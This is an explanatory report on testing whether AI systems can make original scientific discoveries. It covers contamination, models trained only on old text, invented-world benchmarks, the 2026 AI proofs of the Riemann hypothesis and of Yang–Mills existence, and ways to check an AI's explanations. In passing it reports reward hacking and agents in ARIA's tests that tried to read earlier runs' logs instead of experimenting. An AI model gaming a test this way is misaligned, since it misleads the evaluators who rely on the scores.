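Experiments designed to distinguish between theories may not be the best way to find good theories. The Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026) describes a simulation by Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman in which artificial scientists ran experiments, formed theories and shared their results. Those who picked experiments at random developed better theories than those who chose experiments to confirm a theory, refute one or settle a disagreement. Scientists who let theories guide their experiments collected less varied data, so they encountered fewer surprises and grew confident in theories that were often wrong.

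AutoCog's researchers found the opposite in a small comparison. With random experiments, the system recovered the take-the-best strategy in all three runs, but never recovered repeating the last answer or following the least reliable expert. With experiments that its agents designed, it recovered repeating the last answer in all three runs and following the least reliable expert in two. Three runs per strategy is very little evidence, and the simulated participants each followed one simple rule, whereas Dubova's artificial scientists faced a more open-ended world. AutoCog requires a theory to fit every past experiment, which offers some protection against narrow data but can't help with kinds of choices that no experiment has included.

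In their preregistered test, Prystawski and colleagues sensibly chose half of the picture displays for their expected information gain and half at random. One discovered model failed to beat the best starting model overall. It did somewhat better than the starting model on the displays chosen for information gain and somewhat worse on the random ones. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance, but a test without the random displays would have made the discovered model look better.

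## Testing originality with withheld knowledge and invented worlds

The language model inside AutoCog was almost certainly trained on text about prospect theory, so nobody can tell how much of the theory of diminishing sensitivity the system worked out itself. This problem is called contamination. It occurs when the answer to a test, or a strong hint of it, is in the model's training text or somewhere the model can look it up. Success on such a test can't show whether the model could have found the answer unaided.

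### Telling a model to forget

The easiest remedy is to tell a model to answer as if it were an earlier year. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested this on three models. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time when a question asked directly about something that changed after the pretended date, such as who is president. It worked only 19.2% of the time when the question was about something else but the later event affected the answer. For example, a model told that it is 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because nobody yet knew of the pandemic that delayed them to 2021. Models that reason before answering did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports further gains from better prompts.

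A test of discovery requires this harder kind of forgetting. A model told not to mention Einstein could comply and still favour the line of thought that led to general relativity, because a century of later physics has shaped which ideas it rates as promising.

Researchers have also tried disguising the answer. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewords landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and asks models to reconstruct the solutions. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a model which of two rival accounts, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's theory, was a true reinterpretation of the facts. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the real names, but in only 48%, about chance, with the names replaced. The paper concludes that the model behaved as though it was recalling rather than judging.

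Memory doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. The researchers had made up two of the five pairs, and accuracy on those also fell from 83% to 25% without the names. Names may make a story easier to follow. The model was right about relativity every time, even when the episode was disguised, perhaps because it is so famous that the model recognized its outline.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a result from a trained model, together with the knowledge that directly supports it, and then asking the model to derive the result again. This would allow tests on large modern models. But researchers would have to decide which knowledge supports a result such as relativity, and the test's reliability would depend on how well they removed it.

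### The Einstein test

A more thorough remedy is to keep the answer out of the model's training data. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed training a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. He thinks this could test for general intelligence, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026).

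The 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein's equivalence principle dates from 1907, so the training text could include the idea that Zahavy thinks a language model could not have reached. Most of the remaining work was finding the right mathematics, which Zahavy concedes a current model might manage. A 1906 cutoff would better test whether a model could reach the principle itself.

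虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) describes a version of the test in which the model's training data ends in 1901 and it has to find special relativity, Einstein's theory of 1905. The article predicts that any current model would fail because its standards of plausibility come from the old texts. Felin and Holweg make much the same argument about Galileo, and the test could settle it.

*The Einstein Test* (2025) proposed the general idea a year before the New Delhi summit, and a fuller protocol followed in May 2026. The developers first submit their system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that preceded it, which the system can train on and consult during the test. The testers describe the problems that puzzled scientists at the time, while trying not to point out clues that look important only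 in hindsight. A team of experts acts as research assistants, supplying the data if the system asks for an experiment that was possible in the period. This gives the system some of the freedom John Snow had to collect new data.

To pass, the system has to produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. This could be hard to judge. Lorentz's theory used the same equations as special relativity to convert one observer's measurements into another's, but it kept the aether, the medium physicists thought light travelled through. If a system proposed Lorentz's theory, the committee would have to decide whether having the same equations was enough to pass.

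Wolf's version uses a recent discovery, so researchers can test a full-sized model without training one specially, but they have to wait for a discovery of the right importance. The pieces of the discovery may also already have been published, as they were for the bacterial elements that take phage tails.

### Models trained on old text

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried the historical version on a small scale. He trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1900, and gave it four physics problems. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but doesn't give each one more energy, which is hard to explain if light is a continuous wave. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light comes in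 separate packets of energy.

Hla's model sometimes came close, for example when it described light in "disconnected parts", but it had no way to calculate the energy of each part. 张 reports that the model failed in most cases, often by imitating the phrasing of old physics texts.

Hla also has doubts about the successes. His prompts stated the contradiction between the observations and the old theory, whereas Einstein had to recognise it himself. Modern language models also helped with the later stages of training and graded the answers, which can pass modern knowledge to the model even if it was trained on no modern books. If a grader trained on texts about quantum physics gives higher scores to answers about packets of light, training will make such answers more common. Hla was also concerned about reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the score is meant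 to measure.

Larger models have followed, including talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, including Igor Sikorsky's helicopter and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. They have already tested whether talkie can learn to program from a few examples, although its training text predates digital computers. It solved only very simple problems. In one case, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

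*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on a collection of 54 billion tokens. In later training, each example answer could use only words from a particular old passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the". *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) extends the approach to Polish, with 3.1 billion words from before 1918, and also mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. These projects make the historical test more practical, but so far most of the work has been building the models and testing their knowledge.

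### Leaks from the future

The model talkie is contaminated with later information, although Levine and colleagues call models like it "contamination-free by construction". It correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and it has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Later text can get into the training data when a document is misdated or when a reprint of an old book includes a modern introduction or footnotes.

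Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date journals. A catalogue may date every volume to the year the journal began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a filter for text from before 1913.

They also asked the models about 1,744 historical events. TypewriterLM gave fully correct answers for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. The second figure is limited evidence against leakage, because the model could describe so few of the events it was supposed to know about. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, about sixteen would have leaked for every one it described correctly. A leaked hint about physics could be even harder to spot, since one footnote in a later edition of a textbook might be enough to supply it.

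### What a small model's failure can show

Modern models train on many trillions of tokens, but far less old text is available. Fewer people were writing, and their work was published on paper, so people have to scan the pages and software has to transcribe them. Levine and colleagues report that a model trained on standard machine transcriptions reaches only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. Newer software reads damaged pages better, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

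Little of the surviving text is physics. Papers from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's collection, although some of its books also cover science. Both talkie and TypewriterLM were trained mainly on English text, but Einstein and Planck published their most important early papers in German.

Luo and colleagues compared several of these models on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

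| Model | Latest text | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | 1900 | 3.3 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Some of the questions assume modern knowledge or use modern phrasing, which puts the historical models at a disadvantage. Even so, a model that does no better than guessing on the harder school questions was unlikely to discover general relativity, so its failure provides almost no evidence about whether language models in general could.

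Other weaknesses would interfere with the test. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that models trained only on historical text were best at assigning high probabilities to answers that fit the period, but could not compete with commercial models when they had to write the answers themselves. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note that talkie is less able than leading models to stay coherent in long conversations. This would interfere with the test because working out a theory usually takes a long argument.

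A useful control would be a modern model of the same size. Levine and colleagues built one for talkie, with the same design and amount of computing but trained on text from the web. If the modern model, which has probably read about relativity, could not follow the derivation when walked through it step by step, talkie's failure to invent the theory would be evidence about its size, not its originality. Talkie's failure would be more informative if the modern model could follow the derivation easily. Levine and colleagues also estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which is still far behind current models.

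### Inventing a world

Researchers can avoid the leaks by making up the laws. Nobody has published the answers, so researchers can test the most capable models available instead of small ones.

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, invented a world where force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration. A cart pushed steadily in that world moves at a constant speed and stops as soon as the push ends. Pushing it for twice as long moves it twice as far, whereas in our world, without friction, a cart starting from rest would go four times as far during the push.

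The models received ten to twelve everyday descriptions of what happens in a world. They had to infer its rules, state them precisely, predict new cases and then review their own work. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 trials in the F = mv world, 6 of 15 in a world that follows Aristotle's physics, and none of 15 in "Decay World", which has unfamiliar laws in four areas.

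In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often calculated its size with the physics of our world. With the cart, the equivalent mistake would be to say correctly that a longer push takes it further, but that it goes four times as far instead of twice. The models that Huang and colleagues tested on the altered Beer–Lambert law similarly relied on the familiar version. In at least two-thirds of the trials that contained an earlier error, the model reported no error when it reviewed its own work.

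### Albert's five worlds

Zhang's models had to work with the observations they received, but the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding agency, let its system run experiments. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, a group of agents that explores five simulated worlds covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has three to six simulated instruments and about five rules that differ from those on Earth.

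One agent makes the first observations. Another proposes several hypotheses and experiments to test them, a third chooses which to pursue, and a fourth runs the experiment. The last three agents repeat their steps until the system submits a theory or 24 hours pass. Language models then count how many of the real rules the theory contains, and people have checked many of the counts.

GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules and all but one of the causal rules. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two of the chemistry rules. Neither found more than three rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and those three worlds contain rules that no model found. If every world has exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini at most 16. The best scores had risen considerably over the previous six months, and newer models have since replaced both, so these results are a poor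 guide to what current systems can do.

The scoring was generous in two ways. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best result. A model with a 50% chance of finding all the rules in one run has an 87.5% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. ARIA also didn't deduct points for wrong rules, so a system could submit forty rules, five of them right, and get full marks. A chemist who received that list would have to test all forty. However, ARIA gave no credit for partly correct rules.

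Even an invented world can be contaminated. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting, so ARIA isolated the runs from one another. It has also kept the rules secret so that they don't end up in future training data. The secrecy is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how unfamiliar the rules are. ARIA also says that worlds designed with the help of language models may suit language models.

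### What a pass would prove

If a model trained on a leak-free library from 1906 produced general relativity, nobody could say it had retrieved the theory. The result would refute the claim that text alone can't lead a language model to such an idea, but it might not show that the model could recognise the idea as a good one. If the model wrote 10,000 theories and one was general relativity, physicists today would pick it out quickly because they know the answer, but physicists in 1907 would have had 10,000 to examine. A stricter test would make the model choose the best of its theories before anyone graded them.

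Passing a test in an invented world would show that a system can plan experiments and infer rules it has never read. It would be weaker evidence that the system could do the same in a real laboratory, where nobody guarantees that there are about five rules or that the available instruments can reveal them. The system might also pass without explaining anything, since there may be no deeper reason behind the five rules for it to find. Designers could instead build a world in which one hidden mechanism produces all five rules, and give credit only to a system that identifies the mechanism and uses it to predict a sixth rule.

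Shalyt and colleagues recommend both kinds of test, partly because the results could help explain a lack of AI discoveries about the real world. Some people think physics has no simple, testable revolutions left. That view would become more plausible if AI systems could rediscover old theories from old text and find simple ones in invented worlds, but still produced nothing comparable about the real world.

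## What AI's results in mathematics and physics contain

In 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems. These results are the best evidence so far that AI can produce something new to humanity, because nobody had known the answers and so contamination can't explain the solutions. Most of the results are proofs, though, and a proof can show that something is true without giving much idea why.

### Four proofs

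In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and its model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are distributed. In October OpenAI had announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proof-checking software has confirmed every step of both proofs. The second half of the Yang–Mills problem, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

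The other two concern computing. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n³ steps. In 1969 Volker Strassen multiplied two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight, and repeating his trick on larger tables lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Decades of further work brought it to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. OpenAI's proof puts it at exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). For very large tables, doubling n therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the best possible method.

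The startup Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits what quantum computers can do. On most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. This helps explain why the known exponential savings depend on data with a special structure, such as a hidden repeating pattern. But Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had already proposed the idea that the AI system proved.

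### Waves in the primes

Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any number x. For a million, it gives about 78,627, which is 129 too many. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Bernhard Riemann connected such errors in 1859 to a function now called the Riemann zeta function. The errors behave like a sum of waves, one for each relevant point where the function equals zero. Each wave grows roughly in proportion to x^β, where β is the real part of its zero. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, β is ½ for all of these zeros, which would keep the errors close to √x in size.

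If a single zero had β = 0.6, its wave would outgrow √x by a factor of x^0.1, which is 100,000 when x is 10⁵⁰. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the proof rules out such waves by first showing that certain weighted sums over the primes stay below a bound only slightly higher than √x, throughout long stretches of arbitrarily large numbers. A wave from a zero with β above ½ would eventually exceed that bound. The zeros come in pairs on opposite sides of ½, so ruling out a β above ½ also rules out one below it.

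The hard part was proving the upper bound. The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to count the solutions of equations in finite number systems. He built a polynomial that has a zero repeated m times at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so there are at most D/m solutions. For example, if D is 100 and m is 5, there are at most 20 solutions.

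A repeated zero of a polynomial is a point where its derivative is also zero. Whole numbers have no derivatives in the usual sense, so repeated zeros are hard to imitate with them. Alpöge and Claude did so with a chain of "theta lifts", an existing technique for turning a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Claude suggested using about √x links for primes up to x, which is about a thousand links for primes up to a million.

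Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. He directed Claude towards a situation that resembled a simpler case where two of the ideas already worked together. Claude then did much of the technical work, some of it in areas Alpöge had not mastered. Claude therefore contributed ideas as well as calculations, but it did not find the approach alone.

Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* recounts that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a problem like this one would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October Tao still thought the problem was beyond current AI. According to Zador, mathematicians have so far found no new type of mathematics in the proof. It might still make the kind of new connection Tao described, since it applies Stepanov's idea in the theory of theta lifts.

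Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching further ahead than a person could. The comparison fits the amount of work involved, but the rules of chess fix which moves are available. A mathematician or a model can introduce a new definition at any point in a proof, so a long search may also produce new concepts.

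### How much of the proof is an explanation

Fortune (2026) quotes a definition in which understanding something means making it "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. The Riemann proof did not meet that standard when it came out. It was about 17 million lines of computer code, and Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. Romero (2026) wrote in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that people now knew the hypothesis was true without knowing the "hows" or "whys".

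Most of that length turned out to be unnecessary. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records that Luke Sernau, working with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines five days later. By Deutsch's criterion, nearly all the details of the original were easy to vary. In early December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation from an average over certain primes, but did not derive the arithmetic bound it relies on. The step from the bound to the hypothesis is therefore fairly easy to follow, but the reason the primes satisfy the bound is still spread over a very long argument.

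The argument also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a large family of related functions, which describe, for example, how evenly the primes divide between those ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9. This breadth is one mark of an explanation, because a proof that worked only for Riemann's original function would have been more likely to rest on a coincidence.

Earlier, in October 2026, AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement in which β always stays below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked this proof, and that one mathematician called the implications "staggering".

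### A theory that physicists already used

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down their theory in 1954, and versions of it now describe every force except gravity. Physicists calculate with it using approximations and simulations that have passed many tests. 4gravitons (2026) explains in *Yang-Mills Exists* that nobody had shown that the full theory, without approximations, followed from a consistent set of axioms.

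A quantum field fluctuates at every scale, however small, and adding up all the fluctuations gives infinite answers. One way to avoid this is to replace space and time with a grid of points, where the sums are finite, and then make the grid finer. The theory exists if its predictions approach fixed values as the spacing shrinks to zero. In the 1980s Tadeusz Bałaban made much progress by repeatedly averaging the field over small blocks of the grid and showing that the theory kept nearly the same form each time.

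OpenAI took its proof to David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for work on these theories, and he assembled a committee to examine it. One member, Arthur Jaffe, is a leading figure in making quantum field theories mathematically rigorous. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that the first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the object OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed.

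The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction depends on. The committee's statement does not name that work, but Bałaban's papers are an obvious candidate. Alpöge and Ethan Sussman had worked through Bałaban's argument in their own attempt to solve the problem, and they posted their unfinished work after OpenAI had obtained its result.

The same thing had happened in September with the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hours before OpenAI announced its solution, Tristan Buckmaster described the progress he had made with Alpöge. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), they were building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. When two groups with similar tools get close to a solution at about the same time, earlier researchers have probably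 brought it within reach. That makes it harder to credit the whole idea to a machine, although the final step wasn't easy, since people had failed to take it.

The Yang–Mills proof gives physicists firmer grounds for using the theory without changing its description of nature. Proving the mass gap, the unsolved half of the problem, would explain more. It would derive from the theory's equations that even the lightest particle made purely of gluons, the carriers of the strong force, must have some mass, although the equations give gluons themselves none. Antipov (2026) points out in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* that most of the mass of a human body comes from the motion and interaction of particles, with gluons playing a central part.

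### Fifty unpublished problems

In theoretical physics, AI has advanced furthest in calculation. Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru asked other physicists for problems whose solutions they had worked out but never published. Each would take a leading researcher about a day. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that the best models solved about 60% of the problems available by September, and that GPT-6 Astra then solved nearly 90% of the finished set of 50.

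Raju's team showed Astra the human answers to the remaining problems and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the mistakes were in the human answers. It was right in all but one case, which made its true score 49 out of 50. It had received a single prompt per problem, at an average cost of less than $3. The team was right to let Astra persuade them, because the disagreement was about specific steps that they could check.

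Raju does not plan a second version because the contributors had already sent the hardest well-defined calculations they could. He could ask a model about open research, but nobody would have an answer to compare with the model's. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote one of the faulty answers. He now has Astra check one of his old papers a day and says it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them.

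Another physicist said Claude Opus 5.5 took ten hours to reproduce the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculation. This is weaker evidence than Raju's test because the thesis may have been in the model's training data.

AI has also helped with new results. Andrew Strominger of Harvard and his colleagues found that a kind of gluon scattering that physicists generally believed to be impossible can happen when the particles' motions line up in a special way. They worked out the formulas by hand for up to six gluons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 simplified these, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. A version of the model then found a proof that, according to *The Physics Department That Slowed Down*, human physicists had not found. In this report's terms, the model used induction to find the formula and deduction to prove it. The researchers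 had chosen the problem and supplied the first cases.

*AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam* (Dumé, August 2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which the laureate already had the problem and the model helped with the mathematics.

Work of this kind is becoming cheap. The blog 4gravitons describes a case in which about $1,000 of computing produced a significant next step in an existing research programme, and contrasts it with the $15 million spent on solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics. It considers the cheaper result good evidence of what an ordinary theorist can now afford, though not of whether AI can make a field-defining breakthrough.

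### Taste in problems

If models can do the calculations, physicists may contribute mainly by deciding what to calculate. Physics World reports that the four experts on the closing panel of the Denver meeting, where Ginsberg called asking questions a human domain, seemed to agree that people contribute "taste", "creativity" or good questions. Schwartz partly agrees, although he expects AI to overtake human intelligence within five years. According to APS News (2026), he told the meeting that taste, a sense for which problems are interesting, will be a key scientific skill.

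Others expect AI to take over more of the work. Jared Kaplan, a former theoretical physicist who co-founded Anthropic, has forecast that AI will write papers as good as those of the top physicists. 4gravitons (2026) responds in *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* that technology will not determine when theorists are replaced.

The 2026 proofs support both sides. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37. Wolf's reply to move 37 applies here too, because Riemann had set the problem 167 years earlier. But solving a hard problem involves choosing many smaller ones, and Claude's suggestion about the length of the chain was such a choice, so it is difficult to separate calculating sharply from choosing questions. Nobody has yet shown that a model can pick,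 from a whole field, the question that will matter most in ten years, and testing this would take about ten years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, focuses on testing rather than taste. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his argument that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If he is right, AI should soon master most calculations in physics but have more trouble with quantum gravity, where available experiments may not distinguish between theories.

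### Why a theory of nature needs more than a proof

Riemann's question had a fixed meaning and a definite answer. Once someone has proved that answer from the accepted axioms, no later observation can overturn it, whereas observations can overturn a theory of nature. If an accelerator found particles that violated Yang–Mills theory, physicists would need a different theory, but OpenAI's theorem would still be true.

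Physicists also have to decide which concepts to put in a theory, and the evidence may not favour the right ones at first. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) reports that Yang and Mills' theory seemed to imply a particle with electric charge and no mass, which doesn't exist in nature. Wolfgang Pauli had made similar calculations earlier but did not publish them because of this problem. Yang and Mills published anyway. Yang later said this was first because the theory was "very very beautiful", and second because the mathematics of fields was still immature and might resolve the problem.

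Later physicists found ways for such theories to agree with observation. A program that rejected every hypothesis in conflict with the data, like the filter in the greenhouse example, would have rejected Yang and Mills's theory in 1954. But many beautiful theories have failed, so a program that kept them all would do no better. Yang and Mills judged that their theory was worth keeping when no proof or experiment of the time could have settled the question. None of the AI results of 2026 required a comparable judgement.

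No AI result has yet replaced an accepted account of nature. The nearest candidate is the part of OpenAI's October announcement that went beyond pure Yang–Mills theory to a grand unified theory, which treats the three non-gravitational forces as aspects of a single force. The committee released this material on 25 November and marked it as unassessed. Even a correct proof would show only that the theory is mathematically consistent. Most grand unified theories predict that protons occasionally decay, but no experiment has detected this.

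## Checking an explanation that an AI proposes

A formal proof is the most reliable check on an AI's work, but it can only show what follows from agreed axioms. Scientists have to rely on weaker checks for explanations of nature, from experiments down to the opinion of someone who has read the argument. Many AI-generated ideas get only the weakest checks because those take the least effort.

### Formal proof

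Lean, the software that mathematicians used to check the Riemann proof, is a programming language in which an author writes definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. For example, an even number is twice some whole number, so to prove that two even numbers add up to an even number, the author writes them as 2k and 2m and supplies k + m as the whole number that gives their sum when doubled. The kernel then confirms that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). It applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so mathematicians could accept 17 million lines of code without reading them all.

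*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), published the day after the proof, reports that the proof met four criteria. The formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed. It proves that exact statement, which two independent programs compared with the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Finally, Lean's own kernel and several separately written checkers accept the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also reports that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

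The separate checkers matter because a kernel can have bugs. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Trail of Bits used a kernel bug, since patched, to make Lean mark a bogus short proof as checked. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, though he has not seen an agent try to exploit one unless asked to. He wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof of its correctness.

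A valid proof of the wrong statement is harder to guard against. Suppose a theorem begins "let x be greater than 5 and less than 3". No such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof that x has any property. Rute (2025), on a Lean discussion forum, warned about inconsistent assumptions like these and about extra axioms, each of which "makes the proof twice as hard to trust". *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that with a formal proof, people only have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. Experts had a carefully vetted statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, but a new theory brings new definitions. The first formal theorem about Yang–Mills turned out to be slightly too weak.

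When a proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose, readers have to find the mistakes. On the day the Riemann code came out, Ravi Vakil also shared a rival attempt, a 940-page draft by a human author, Alessandro Masullo. Readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

Lean can't settle a question about nature in the same way, because the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms, as Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*.

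### Predictions made in advance

The best check on an explanation of nature is a preregistered experiment. Without a plan published in advance, scientists can keep analysing the data until a result supports their theory. If each analysis has a 5% chance of wrongly supporting a false theory, 20 independent analyses have a 64% chance of producing at least one false success. With a single analysis fixed in advance, the chance stays at 5%. Preregistration is especially useful with AI agents, which can try hundreds of analyses overnight. If an independent group repeats the preregistered experiment, the chance that both experiments wrongly support the theory by luck is 0.25%. The second group may also catch a faulty instrument or a programming mistake.

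A successful prediction does little to favour an explanation if its main rival predicts the same thing, as the threshold theory did in AutoCog's preregistered study. A prediction can also succeed even when the explanation behind it is wrong. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, asked coding agents to find a way to distinguish muons from electrons in a simulated detector in ice. The agents could use the arrival times of the light each particle produces.

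Three of the five agents that received no hints correctly noticed that early light matters, but they wrongly explained that electrons produce a sharper initial burst than muons. They measured the share of light that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event, which in one comparison at 10 metres was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. In the first nanosecond, however, 37% of the muons' light arrived but only 17% of the electrons'. The agents' measure was higher for electrons because electrons produce much more light in total, so a few late arrivals stretched the length of each event and most of the remaining light fell into its first quarter.

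Repeating the measurement at 10 metres would have given the same result and made the explanation look better. At 25 metres the difference disappeared, with 51% for both particles. In 7 of 28 runs, Eulig found a wrong mechanism behind a result that looked right. The sample is small, and the runs come from a single simulation and mostly used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have replaced. Still, replications well beyond this simulation should also test an explanation under conditions where it might fail.

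### Backtesting and agreement with established theory

Backtesting is cheaper because other people have already run the experiments. Agreement with later papers shows that a theory fits results the system could not have read. But a theory can be tested this way only if others have published relevant results, which is why most of Theorizer's novel laws went untested. Researchers also designed those later experiments to answer their own questions, so the results may not distinguish the theory from its rivals.

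Checking a theory against established knowledge requires no new data. Suppose an AI proposes that the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth is L/g, where L is its length in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared. L/g has units of seconds squared, so it can't be a time. The square root, √(L/g), has units of seconds and passes the check. So does 5√(L/g), though the correct formula for small swings is 2π√(L/g). Checking units catches some mistakes but can't identify the right formula. Still, skipping the check can be expensive. Cornelio and colleagues recall that NASA lost a $125 million Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a mix-up between pounds and newtons.

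Checking an explanation against accepted theory is weaker than testing it by experiment because the theory may be wrong, as classical physics was when Planck's formula contradicted it. When an AI's explanation conflicts with an accepted theory, it makes sense to look for a mistake in the explanation first, but not to reject it just because of the conflict.

### Grading by experts or models

The weakest check is to have someone read the explanation and score it. A grader can notice a gap in the argument or a badly designed experiment, but doesn't make any new observations.

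Experts often disagree about how good a paper is. In *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), volunteer reviewers used a six-level scale to rate papers that an automated system had written about AI. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, the reviewers gave identical ratings to 28% and differed by two or more levels on 24%. Reviewers also disagree about human-written papers. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers in 2021, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them.

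AI models can judge explanations faster, but their scores vary from model to model. They may also share the weaknesses of the model that proposed the explanation, since developers often train models with human feedback. Cornelio and colleagues note that such training rewards answers that look correct to the people rating them. The scores can still help a laboratory decide what to test first.

### Is the idea new?

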